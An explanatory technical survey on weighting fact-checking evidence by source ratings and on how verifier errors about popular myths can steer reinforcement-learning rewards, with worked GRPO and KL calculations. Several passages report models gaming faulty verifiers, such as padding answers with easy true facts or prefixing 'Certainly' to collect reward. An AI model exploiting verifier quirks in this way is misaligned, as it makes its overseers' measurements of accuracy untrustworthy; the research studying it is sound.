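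## Filtering and weighting evidence by the quality of its source

When real pages repeat a misconception, a verifier needs a basis for giving them less weight than the pages that correct it. Agreement filters and AI-text detectors use the text of the pages. Another approach uses the publisher's identity, usually through a source rating, a score for how reliable a publisher or web domain is.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A Google search returned conflicting articles from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency. Under VeriScore's rule, this conflict makes the claim inconclusive. A verifier that accounted for Mehr's poor record could give the BBC article more weight and reject the claim.

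A developer can use this kind of knowledge to have the verifier search only approved sites, drop results from low-rated sites, rank well-rated sites higher, or show the judging model a description of each source.

### Searching only approved sites

Approved-site lists work best in fields with a few central authorities. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a checker for scientific claims that searches only reputable domains, including the medical database PubMed, the World Health Organization and several US health agencies. Developers can replace the list to suit another field.

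General claims need a much longer list. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) presents one for Japan with 1,397 domains. It includes the sites of 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections cited at least twice. For each claim, the system takes the top 30 Google results, discards those from domains that aren't on the list, and keeps up to ten pages.

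Such a list favours publishers that someone can hold to account, but their pages can still be inaccurate. Company sites carry advertising, like the Red Bull slogan that GopherCite quoted as evidence. Wikipedia's citations can also be wrong, as they were in the toaster hoax.

Like OpenFC's tests, the Japanese list leaves out fact-checking sites. This makes the test fairer, but it also removes some of the most useful pages for checking popular misconceptions. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, notes that researchers regard using earlier fact-checks as "cheating", although misleading claims often recur and looking up earlier fact-checks is highly effective in practice.

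A less restrictive method is to list the trusted domains in the prompt, as a public information service running on Gemini 3 Pro does. The model can still cite other sites. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), which describes the service, cautions that a citation from outside the list "is not necessarily untrustworthy".

The narrowest option is to accept evidence only from a single encyclopedia. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked claims from model-written biographies against web search, and then against the subject's Wikipedia article with the same verifier. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. Some of this gap may be because the study used a 2023 copy of Wikipedia and only one article per person.

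Some of the claims that lost their support may have been false, in which case checking against Wikipedia gave the more accurate verdict. But many were probably true details that an encyclopedia would leave out. The comparison doesn't distinguish the false claims from the omitted details.

Saeed and Razniewski found a similar pattern in their audit of 20,092 claims from model-written encyclopedia articles. They generated articles by following links outward from a starting subject. As they moved further out and Wikipedia's coverage thinned, the share of claims that their verifier rated true fell from 94% to 56%. The share it rated false stayed below 2%, so nearly all of the change came from claims it could not verify. They conclude that the model wasn't stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects, which may be right, but an unverifiable claim could also be an error that nobody has written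 about.

### Who rates websites

The other three options need information about each site. Researchers often get it from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that grades publishers' factual reporting from "very high" to "very low" and labels their political bias separately. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) used MBFC's ratings for about 8,000 domains.

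NewsGuard employs journalists to score sites from 0 to 100 and sells the scores to consumers and businesses. It gives the Russian state news agency TASS 15. According to NewsGuard's own figures (2026), its browser extension has ratings for more than 13,000 news and information sites, and its wider data cover more than 35,000 online sources, which account for over 95% of engagement.

Even NewsGuard's 35,000 sources are few compared with the number of sites that searches can return. The 10,000 how-to queries from He and Govindan, described earlier, led to 59,046 different sites. Vykopal and colleagues' MBFC data would have covered at most 14% of those sites, and NewsGuard's sources at most 59%. The share of search results with a rating would be higher, because popular sites appear more often.

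Coverage also varies by country. *WildSEEK* (2026) warns that MBFC covers only Western sources and recommends replacing it for tests in other languages. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) calls MBFC's ratings "contested and Anglophone-centric".

In May 2026, NewsGuard announced that its ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". They appear only for people who install NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month and adds the ratings to the links a chatbot cites. The announcement doesn't mention OpenAI or Google using the ratings to choose sources, so the ratings can help a subscriber judge an answer but don't change how the chatbot wrote it.

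New sites are a problem for any rating service. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises a NewsGuard audit of partisan websites that look like local newspapers. One of them, The Alaska Independent, registered its web address only in May 2026. Of 168 answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard built its prompts around twelve of these sites, so the figure doesn't describe election questions in general. NewsGuard also sells a product that addresses the problem.

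Search companies can sometimes deal with such sites without a public rating. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT's answers drew on a group of these sites whose origin is unknown, while Google avoided promoting them in its products.

Language models can help assess some sources that MBFC has not rated. For each unrated source, Ge and colleagues' system collected ten of its article titles and a Wikipedia summary, ran 42 Google queries about it, and had a model describe its history, ownership, bias and failed fact-checks. When the system used such descriptions to sort sources into low, medium and high credibility, it matched human labels 70% of the time.

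Training also affects how much models trust particular publishers. *Brand-as-Memory* found that the trust vision-language models place in eight news outlets correlates with MBFC's ratings, though the models misjudged some outlets. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tests more broadly how well models recognise authoritative sources.

### Dropping and demoting sites

Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025), in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, built a verifier that keeps evidence from a publisher only if MBFC grades its factual reporting as "mostly factual" or better and places it near the political centre or in the "pro-science" category. The political condition can remove accurate evidence, because it excludes any outlet that MBFC labels "left" or "right", even if the outlet's factual reporting is excellent.

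For sites without a rating, the system uses rough signs of quality. It favours .edu, .gov and established .org addresses, sites with a long publication history, and scientific sources indexed in databases such as PubMed. These rules keep some specialist sites that a stricter filter would exclude, but they disadvantage new sources.

The share of links that passed the filter varied widely between sets of claims. More than 86% passed on FEVEROUS and SciFact-Open. On HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, only 9.6% passed for claims needing two articles and 15.8% for those needing three. Trinh and colleagues attribute the low figures to unreliable sources. But some of the rejected links may have come from unrated sites. The published figures don't distinguish these from sites with a bad rating.

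Their system still scored slightly better than the best rival on the two-article claims (a macro F1 of 0.600 against 0.595) and clearly better on the three-article ones (0.617 against 0.501). But it also wrote more varied queries and read whole pages instead of snippets, so these scores don't show whether the filter helped.

A softer option keeps every page but changes the order. Ge and colleagues add a credibility score to the relevance score of each passage:

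*s* = relevance + β × credibility

The number β determines how heavily credibility counts, and it was set to 0.8. The verifier passes only the top few passages to the judging model, so a demoted passage may still be excluded.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies the relevance and credibility scores instead of adding them. This matters when a page from a trusted site barely addresses the claim. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A page from an average sports site discusses Pogba's supposed retirement (relevance 0.6, credibility 0.5), while a page from a top-rated newspaper covers French football in general (relevance 0.25, credibility 1). With these invented numbers, adding ranks the newspaper page first (1.25 to 1.1), but multiplying ranks the sports page first (0.3 to 0.25).

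| Page | Added, with β = 0.8 | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Average site, on the subject | 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Top-rated site, mostly off the subject | 0.25 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.05 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |

Adding the scores puts the off-topic newspaper page first, while multiplying them puts the sports site first, because a page can then no longer rank highly on reputation alone. But multiplication can also work almost like a filter, since a credibility score near zero will push a page to the bottom however relevant it is.

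### The CONFACT experiment

The fourth option keeps all the evidence and gives the judging model a description of each source. *MEDIAREF* (2026) is a public collection of such descriptions, called media background checks, which cover topics such as a publisher's political orientation, factual reliability, editorial practices and ownership. For the Pogba claim, the judging model would receive both articles and a note that one came from an outlet with a record of false reports.

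Ge and colleagues compared this option with dropping and reranking sources. They took 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had labelled true or false and used GPT-4 to turn each into a yes-or-no question. In September 2024, they searched Google for each question and saved the top ten pages. GPT-4 then labelled whether each page supported or refuted the claim.

For 611 claims, the results included pages on both sides. This is 19.2% of the total, although the paper reports 17.8%. These claims form the larger part of a test set called CONFACT, and the smaller part consists of the 287 of them for which human annotators confirmed the conflict.

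Each model read the five passages that best matched the question and answered yes or no. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on the 611 claims. The source information came from MBFC. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no source information | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Direct answer, low-rated sources dropped | 71.5% | 66.3% |
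| Direct answer, credibility added to the ranking score | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Direct answer, source descriptions shown | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no source information | 77.6% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, source descriptions shown | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Majority vote among the passages | 79.9% | 46.0% |
| Always answering "no" | 79.5% | 44.3% |

Majority voting has the highest accuracy but is nearly useless. Of the 611 claims, 486 were false, so a program that labeled every claim false would be right 79.5% of the time. Majority voting's accuracy and macro F1 are both close to that program's, which suggests that it also labeled nearly every claim false.

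Dropping low-rated sources raised the number of claims answered correctly from 436 to 437, while adding credibility to the ranking score lowered it to 414. Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible sources don't always contain the most relevant evidence. They also suggest that aggressive filtering can remove misleading pages that a model needs to work out why sources disagree.

Showing the model source descriptions raised its correct answers to 447, but asking it to reason step by step without any source information raised them to 474. Adding descriptions to the step-by-step prompt gave only three more correct answers and slightly lowered macro F1. The paper reports a ten-point gain in F1 for Llama 3.1, but no comparison between matching prompts on the 611 claims shows a gain of more than about three points.

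The ratings that a language model supplied for unrated sites had mixed effects. When Ge and colleagues used them to drop sources, accuracy fell to 67.1%, below the result with no filter. When they showed the longer descriptions to the judging model and asked for a direct answer, accuracy rose to 75.0%. This may be because the judging model can ignore a mistaken description but can't recover a page the filter has deleted.

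A sample of 50 wrong answers included cases where three low-credibility sources outweighed one authoritative source, even though the model had information about all of them. The model-written ratings also contained errors. On a question about whether Britain's deficit had come down under the Conservatives, the system wrongly rated the blog Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and the model followed it instead of the fact-checkers at Full Fact.

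CONFACT includes only claims that some pages support and others contradict. If all the pages agree, as they may for a myth that nobody has corrected, source information can't change which side wins. It could still lead a judging model to answer "inconclusive" if the pages seem unreliable enough, but CONFACT doesn't include that option.

### Source warnings with newer models

The main CONFACT results come from three small models released in 2024. Ge and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with step-by-step reasoning, and source descriptions raised its accuracy only from 78.2% to 79.1%.

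Schlichtkrull tested 19 models, many of them larger and newer, and found a much bigger effect. In each of 60 invented scenarios, in areas such as health, finance and charity, a research agent found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for a user. Some runs added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows how often some of these models included the misleading document.

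| Model | No help | Refuting sentence | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 91.7% | 46.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

In all 19 models, the warning about the source worked better than the sentence refuting the claim. This suggests that models can use source information well when it is clear and negative.

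Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap. Every document in Schlichtkrull's test was misleading and every warning was critical, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting anything that came with a warning. CONFACT used real publishers, including many with middling reputations, and some of its claims were true. Schlichtkrull reports no comparison with honest documents, so we don't know how many true claims the same warnings would have led the models to reject.

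A model that rejects everything a disreputable source publishes is using a shortcut that will fail when the source is right. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in fact-checking agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### What chat assistants cite

Dropping low-rated sites can help only if searches return many of them. Vykopal and colleagues measured how often chat assistants cite such sites. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in six ways, three written as if by a fact-checker and three as if by someone who believed the claim.

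They then calculated the share of cited sources with high or low credibility, using MBFC's ratings and their own categories for sites such as government pages. These shares exclude sources without a rating. The last row counts conversations that cited at least one known disinformation site.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
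| Non-credible sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Average sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversations citing disinformation sites | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

If a verifier's search results resemble these citations, a filter that drops only low-credibility sites would remove about one page in fifty. This may be why dropping sources barely changed the CONFACT results. But an assistant that cites 20 sources has many chances to include a low-credibility one, and about one in seven GPT-5 conversations contained at least one.

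The highest share of non-credible sources on any single topic was 4.6%, for GPT-4o on the war in Ukraine. Together, the four assistants cited disinformation sites about 130 times on this topic, and roughly three-quarters of those sites had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o's non-credible share rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user wrote as a believer instead of a fact-checker, but the margins of error overlap.

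GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its sources were credible and 0.4% were non-credible, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the rest. The system switched modes automatically, so the questions in the two groups may have differed too.

Vykopal and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported what the assistants wrote. Qwen Chat seldom cited a non-credible source, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on such sources. An assistant can therefore have a low average share of non-credible sources and still give a few answers that rely mostly on them.

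Fact-checkers had already debunked all of these claims, which favoured the assistants. About a quarter of the two GPT models' citations were to fact-checking sites, and the models cited at least one such site in nearly nine in ten of their conversations.

### Publishers and statements

A verifier has to judge individual statements, but a source rating describes only the publisher's general record. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they treat credibility as fixed, although an outlet may be more reliable on some topics or in some years than others.

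Reputable outlets also repeat popular misconceptions. *The Independent* and *The Daily Telegraph* both printed the invented name "Brazilian aardvark", and museums and government bodies repeated the toaster hoax. A filter that keeps only well-regarded publishers would probably have kept many of these pages. It might also have removed the first correction, if it appeared on a blog or forum.

Professional fact-checkers look at more than a publisher's reputation. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten of them on five continents for *Show Me the Work*. The fact-checkers described tracing a claim to a primary source, such as a court document, an official statement or raw data. One avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". Another described checking whether a dataset covered the right period, whether anyone had criticised its methods, and whether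 it answered the question.

Warren and colleagues contrast this with automated systems, which tend to rely on secondary sources such as news articles and Wikipedia. A reliability rating can't show whether a newspaper saw the original document or copied another newspaper. In the toaster case, looking for an 1893 patent or catalogue would have been more useful than knowing that *The Scotsman* is generally reliable.

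One alternative is to rate the content itself. *ReliableRAG* (2026) has a language model score whole documents and single statements from 0 to 10. In one of its examples, two Wikipedia pages contain the facts about a handshake deal with Walt Disney that let the University of Oregon base its mascot on Donald Duck. A third, low-credibility page claims the deal involved Mickey Mouse and calls the Donald Duck version a "popular misconception". A statement-level score could catch this claim even if it appeared on a respected site. But the score depends on the scoring model's memory, which may contain the same myth.

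### The cost of strict filtering

A strict filter also removes pages that support true claims. Small specialist sites often have no rating, and a local museum or hobbyist society may be the only publisher that has written about a subject. If the verifier drops its page, the verdict on a true claim changes from supported to inconclusive.

In an invented example, a verifier without a filter marks 90 of 100 true claims and 20 of 100 false claims as supported. With a strict filter, it marks 70 and 8.

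| | No filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| True claims supported, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| False claims supported, out of 100 | 20 | 8 |
| How much "supported" raises the odds that a claim is true | 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 times | 70 ÷ 8 = 8.75 times |
| How much any other verdict raises the odds that a claim is false | 80 ÷ 10 = 8 times | 92 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.1 times |

The filter makes a verdict of "supported" nearly twice as informative, but makes the absence of support much less so.

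The overall effect depends on how many of the claims are true. If a model writes 1,000 claims and 900 are true, the unfiltered verifier marks 810 true claims and 20 false ones as supported, so 2.4% of the supported claims are false. With the filter, it marks 630 true claims and 8 false ones as supported, and the false share falls to 1.3%. The filter therefore removes support from 12 false claims and 180 true ones, or 15 true claims for each false one.

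The filter is therefore worth using if

cost of one false support ÷ cost of one lost true claim > (0.20 × *T*) ÷ (0.12 × *F*)

where *T* and *F* are the numbers of true and false claims. With 900 true claims and 100 false ones, false support has to be more than 15 times as costly as losing support for a true claim. If half of the claims are false, it has to be only about 1.7 times as costly.

When filtering leaves a true claim unconfirmed, the harm depends on what the developer does with inconclusive verdicts. If the developer sets them aside, the harm may be small. If the developer merges them with verdicts of "contradicted", as Song and colleagues did, the filtered verifier labels 362 of the 1,000 claims "unsupported", and 270 of those are true.

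A developer could reduce this drawback by consulting ratings only when pages disagree. An unrated museum page could then support a true claim that nothing contradicts, and the BBC could still outweigh Mehr News on the Pogba claim. But this rule would also let through any falsehood that appears only on poor sites and that no better page contradicts.

The example treats all false claims alike, but a filter is much better at removing rumours that only disreputable sites repeat than false claims that respected publishers also repeat. The eight false claims that still pass would probably include many of the second kind, and popular misconceptions are among the most likely.

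## How false support rewards a model for repeating falsehoods

A source filter does not remove falsehoods that respected publishers repeat. Each one produces a single wrong verdict in ordinary fact-checking, but in reinforcement learning that verdict becomes a reward, which makes the policy more likely to state the falsehood the next time someone asks.

### Two ways to reward an answer

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small Llama model on a reward based on VeriScore, with a larger Llama model as the judging model. Let *T* be the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that the verifier marks as supported. Then

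reward = *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *B*

The first term is close to the share of the answer's claims that are supported (the extra 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims). The second term rewards detail. In the third term, *B* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

They added the last two terms because a policy can raise its supported share without answering the question any better. In an early run, the policy identified Leon Wildes as an immigration lawyer, then added a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Their main model, trained with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, raised its average supported share on six tests from 45.0% to 68.1%. They also used VeriScore for this measurement, so a false claim that the web supports would have counted toward that share. They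 acknowledge that training may bias a model toward the "preferences or quirks" of its verifier.

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a contradiction-only reward, which they call the binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR:

reward = 1 if the judging model finds no contradiction between the answer and the evidence set, and 0 otherwise

The judging model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside eight passages, without splitting it into claims. An answer gets a reward of 0 if the passages contradict any of its statements. An answer that goes beyond the evidence still gets 1, and so does "I don't know".

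They trained Qwen3-8B with each reward, using their own version of the supported-share reward, with these results:

| Measure | Before training | Supported-share reward | Contradiction-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

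Much of the improvement under the contradiction-only reward came from making fewer claims. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On one set of short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When forced to guess, it was about as accurate as before, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer. The size of the gains is uncertain because *Only Say What You Know* reports little or no gain from either reward on Qwen3-8B.

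### One question, eight answers

The training method that compares each reward with its group's average is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and both teams used it. The standard version gives rollout *i* an advantage:

advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues leave out the division. Leaving it out changes the size of an advantage but not its sign, so the same rollouts become more likely.

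Suppose a prompt asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and every page in the evidence set repeats the myth that it causes arthritis. Of eight rollouts, five repeat the myth, two correctly state that knuckle cracking doesn't cause arthritis, and one answers "I don't know." Each of the first seven makes one claim.

Under the contradiction-only reward, the five myth rollouts and the abstention get 1, and the two true ones get 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so

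advantage of the myth and the abstention = (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +0.58

advantage of the truth = (0 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −1.73

The first term of the supported-share reward gives each myth rollout 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 and each of the other three 0. The mean is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so each myth rollout gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29.

The table also includes two other evidence sets. In one, a single page corrects the myth and the judging model detects the conflict. In the other, every page corrects it.

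| Evidence set | Reward | Myth (5 rollouts) | Truth (2) | Abstention (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pages repeat the myth | Contradiction-only | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| All pages repeat the myth | Supported-share | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| One page corrects it | Contradiction-only | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| One page corrects it | Supported-share | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All pages correct it | Contradiction-only | −0.77 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
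| All pages correct it | Supported-share | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With one correction among the pages, the contradiction-only reward favours only abstention, because each of the other answers is contradicted by some page. Abstaining is reasonable when pages conflict, but it also means the policy learns to withhold a true answer. Under VeriScore's rule, both claims are inconclusive, so all eight rollouts get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from this term.

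Chen, Asai and colleagues' system may also miss the correction, because it picks the eight passages separately for each answer by matching words. If the passages for a myth rollout don't include the correction, that rollout still gets its full reward.

The rewards also differ on longer answers. An answer with 19 claims, all supported, earns 19 ÷ 20 = 0.950 from the supported-share term. If the policy adds a myth that the pages support, this rises to 20 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.952. If it instead adds the true claim, which the pages contradict, this falls to 19 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.905. The contradiction-only reward stays at 1 for the myth and drops to 0 for the truth. The supported-share reward therefore gives the policy a small incentive to add a myth. The contradiction-only reward doesn't, but it penalizes correcting a myth much more heavily.

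These figures follow from the formulas. Neither team measured what its reward did to a model's answers about popular misconceptions.

### Why repeated sampling doesn't remove the error

Reinforcement learning tolerates random errors in its rewards well. If a verifier gives the wrong reward 10% of the time, whatever the answer, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and incorrect ones 0.1, so over many rollouts the policy still learns to prefer correct answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) explains that GRPO's advantage largely cancels such errors, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any uniform shift or shrinkage of the rewards. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie et al., 2025) found that training tolerated random flips in up to 40% of rewards.

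False support for a myth is systematic because the same pages lead to the same wrong verdict on every rollout that states the myth. Chen, Asai and colleagues search once for each prompt and save the pages, so a correction published during training would not change the verdict. Drawing more rollouts makes the estimate of the reward more precise but does not correct the error.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a faulty verifier reverses learning. Applied to claims, their measure is

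*J* = share of true claims supported − share of false claims supported

For a single prompt, they show that a correct answer's average advantage exceeds an incorrect answer's by *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, the policy moves toward correct answers, and verifier errors only slow it down. If *J* is zero, the policy drifts without direction. If *J* is negative, it moves toward incorrect answers. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of a model learning to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*.

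A verifier with a high average *J* can still have a negative one on some prompts. In this invented example, 5% of the prompts concern myths that most pages repeat:

| Prompts | Share of prompts | True claims supported | False claims supported | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Popular myths | 5% | 10% | 80% | −0.7 |
| All | 100% | 86% | 13.5% | 0.725 |

A developer who tested this verifier on a mixed sample would measure a *J* of 0.725 and expect training to work. On average it probably would, since the policy would improve on 95% of the prompts. Its growing tendency to repeat myths would hardly affect the overall score.

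The theory treats each prompt separately, but a policy uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from ordinary prompts may carry over to myths. It may state fewer myths if it learns to abstain when unsure, or more if it learns to give the answer most web pages give. None of these studies measured which effect is stronger.

Even random errors may do more harm than the theory predicts. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training small models on school mathematics with deliberately corrupted rewards. These models remained less accurate than those trained on clean rewards, even with many more rollouts per prompt.

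### Experiments with errors that persist

Researchers have studied persistent verifier errors in programming and arithmetic, where they can establish the right answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks. One group earned rewards by passing each task's original tests. There were only about three per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. The other group had to pass about a hundred separate tests per task.

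After 400 training steps, the main model trained on the weak tests was only 0.2 percentage points behind on new tasks. The weak tests had accepted 2,821 programs that the larger set rejected, and Zhang found that about 48% of these had real bugs. But such programs didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the rewards probably selected existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests.

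This is the best evidence here that persistent errors can be fairly harmless, but misconceptions differ in an important way. A correct program usually passes weak tests too, so *J* stays at or above zero. But when every page repeats a myth, the verifier accepts the false answer and rejects the true one. Zhang also mainly measured performance on new tasks, whereas a myth harms answers to the questions the verifier gets wrong.

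Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found much worse outcomes. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, and built a different fault into the verifier in each run:

- **Random errors:** learning was slower, but the models ended up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier.
- **Accepting answers close to the right one:** by about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving.
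- **Accepting any answer containing "Certainly":** the models began their answers with the word, and accuracy levelled off below what a perfect verifier produced.
- **Accepting any answer containing "python":** the models wrote text that looked like code, with arbitrary results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low. A low error rate on a fixed test set is therefore not enough reason to approve a verifier for training.

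In the last two cases, the policy could learn a single trick that worked on every question. Myths have no keyword in common, so a policy would have to learn each one separately, unless a general habit, such as giving the most popular answer, has the same effect as a single trick.

### Corrections that assume constant error rates

Some methods try to undo verifier errors mathematically. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a channel that flips correct and incorrect rewards at different rates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use a similar model. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of incorrect answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, then

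average observed reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true reward

Solving for the true reward gives a correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

Such corrections can help with ordinary errors. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

But a correction based on average rates makes the problem worse for myths. In the invented example, the averages are *a* = 0.135 and *b* = 0.14, so 1 − *a* − *b* = 0.725. On the myth prompts, true answers earn 0.1 on average and false ones 0.8. The correction changes these to

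true answers: (0.1 − 0.135) ÷ 0.725 ≈ −0.05

false answers: (0.8 − 0.135) ÷ 0.725 ≈ 0.92

The false answers' lead grows from 0.70 to 0.97. A correction that multiplies every reward by the same positive number cannot change which answer earns more.

El Mansouri and colleagues' equations allow different error rates for different questions, but their result about where training ends up assumes that *a* + *b* is less than 1. On the myth prompts, the sum is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. With those rates, the formula would divide by a negative number and correctly reverse the rewards. But to know the rates for a particular myth, the developer would already have to know that it is false.

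Cai and colleagues also describe using a language model to recheck answers that a simpler, rule-based verifier rejected. This works well when the answer is a correct fraction in an unexpected format. It would probably help less with a true answer that every retrieved page contradicts, unless the rechecking model looked for other evidence or relied on its memory.

### How far the policy can move

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to limit how far a policy drifts from the original model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which measures how much their probability distributions differ.

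With only two possible answers, we can calculate where training would end. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the original model states the myth, and *p* the probability after training. The policy states the truth the rest of the time. Training maximises

*p* × reward for myth + (1 − *p*) × reward for truth − β × [*p* log(*p* ÷ *p*₀) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*₀))]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *p* is zero:

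reward for myth − reward for truth = β × [log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) − log(*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀))]

Rearranging this gives

odds of myth after = odds of myth before × exp[(reward for myth − reward for truth) ÷ β]

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward gap in place of the evidence. Suppose the original model produces the myth 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.39, raising them to 1.85, so the trained model produces the myth 65% of the time.

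Developers often use a much smaller β. Chen, Asai and colleagues set it to 0.001 for their larger model and 0.003 for their smaller one. At 0.001, the formula multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the policy would eventually state the myth practically every time. Even a penalty this small still affects training. In one comparison, a β of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this.

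GRPO strengthens the push further by dividing by the standard deviation. In El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for this case, the exponent becomes 1 ÷ (β × standard deviation). With the same starting point and β = 0.5, the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and the exponent is 5. One complete round of optimisation would then move the policy from 20% to about 97%.

Chen, Asai and colleagues show that Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. The formula explains why, since two responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other. But a response counts as "error-free" if the evidence doesn't contradict it, so one that repeats a myth can keep its odds relative to accurate responses.

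In the knuckle example, suppose the original model's probabilities match the eight rollouts, and every page repeats the myth. With a very small β, the policy would almost never state the truth, and the ratio of myths to abstentions would stay at five to one. It would state the myth 83% of the time and abstain 17% of the time. Under the supported-share reward, it would state the myth almost every time.

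### What early stopping changes

Training usually ends before the policy reaches the optimum. Chen, Asai and colleagues typically trained for about 2,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and at most four passes through the data. Each prompt produced eight rollouts per pass, or at most 32 in total, which limits how much the policy can learn about any one myth. Related prompts could add to what it learns.

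How fast a myth spreads depends on how often the policy already states it. For a verifier that always accepts the myth and always rejects the truth, Rad and colleagues' equations make the speed proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]^1.5:

| Probability of stating the myth | [*p*(1 − *p*)]^1.5 | Groups of eight rollouts with no myth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.003 | 85% |
| 20% | 0.064 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.4% |

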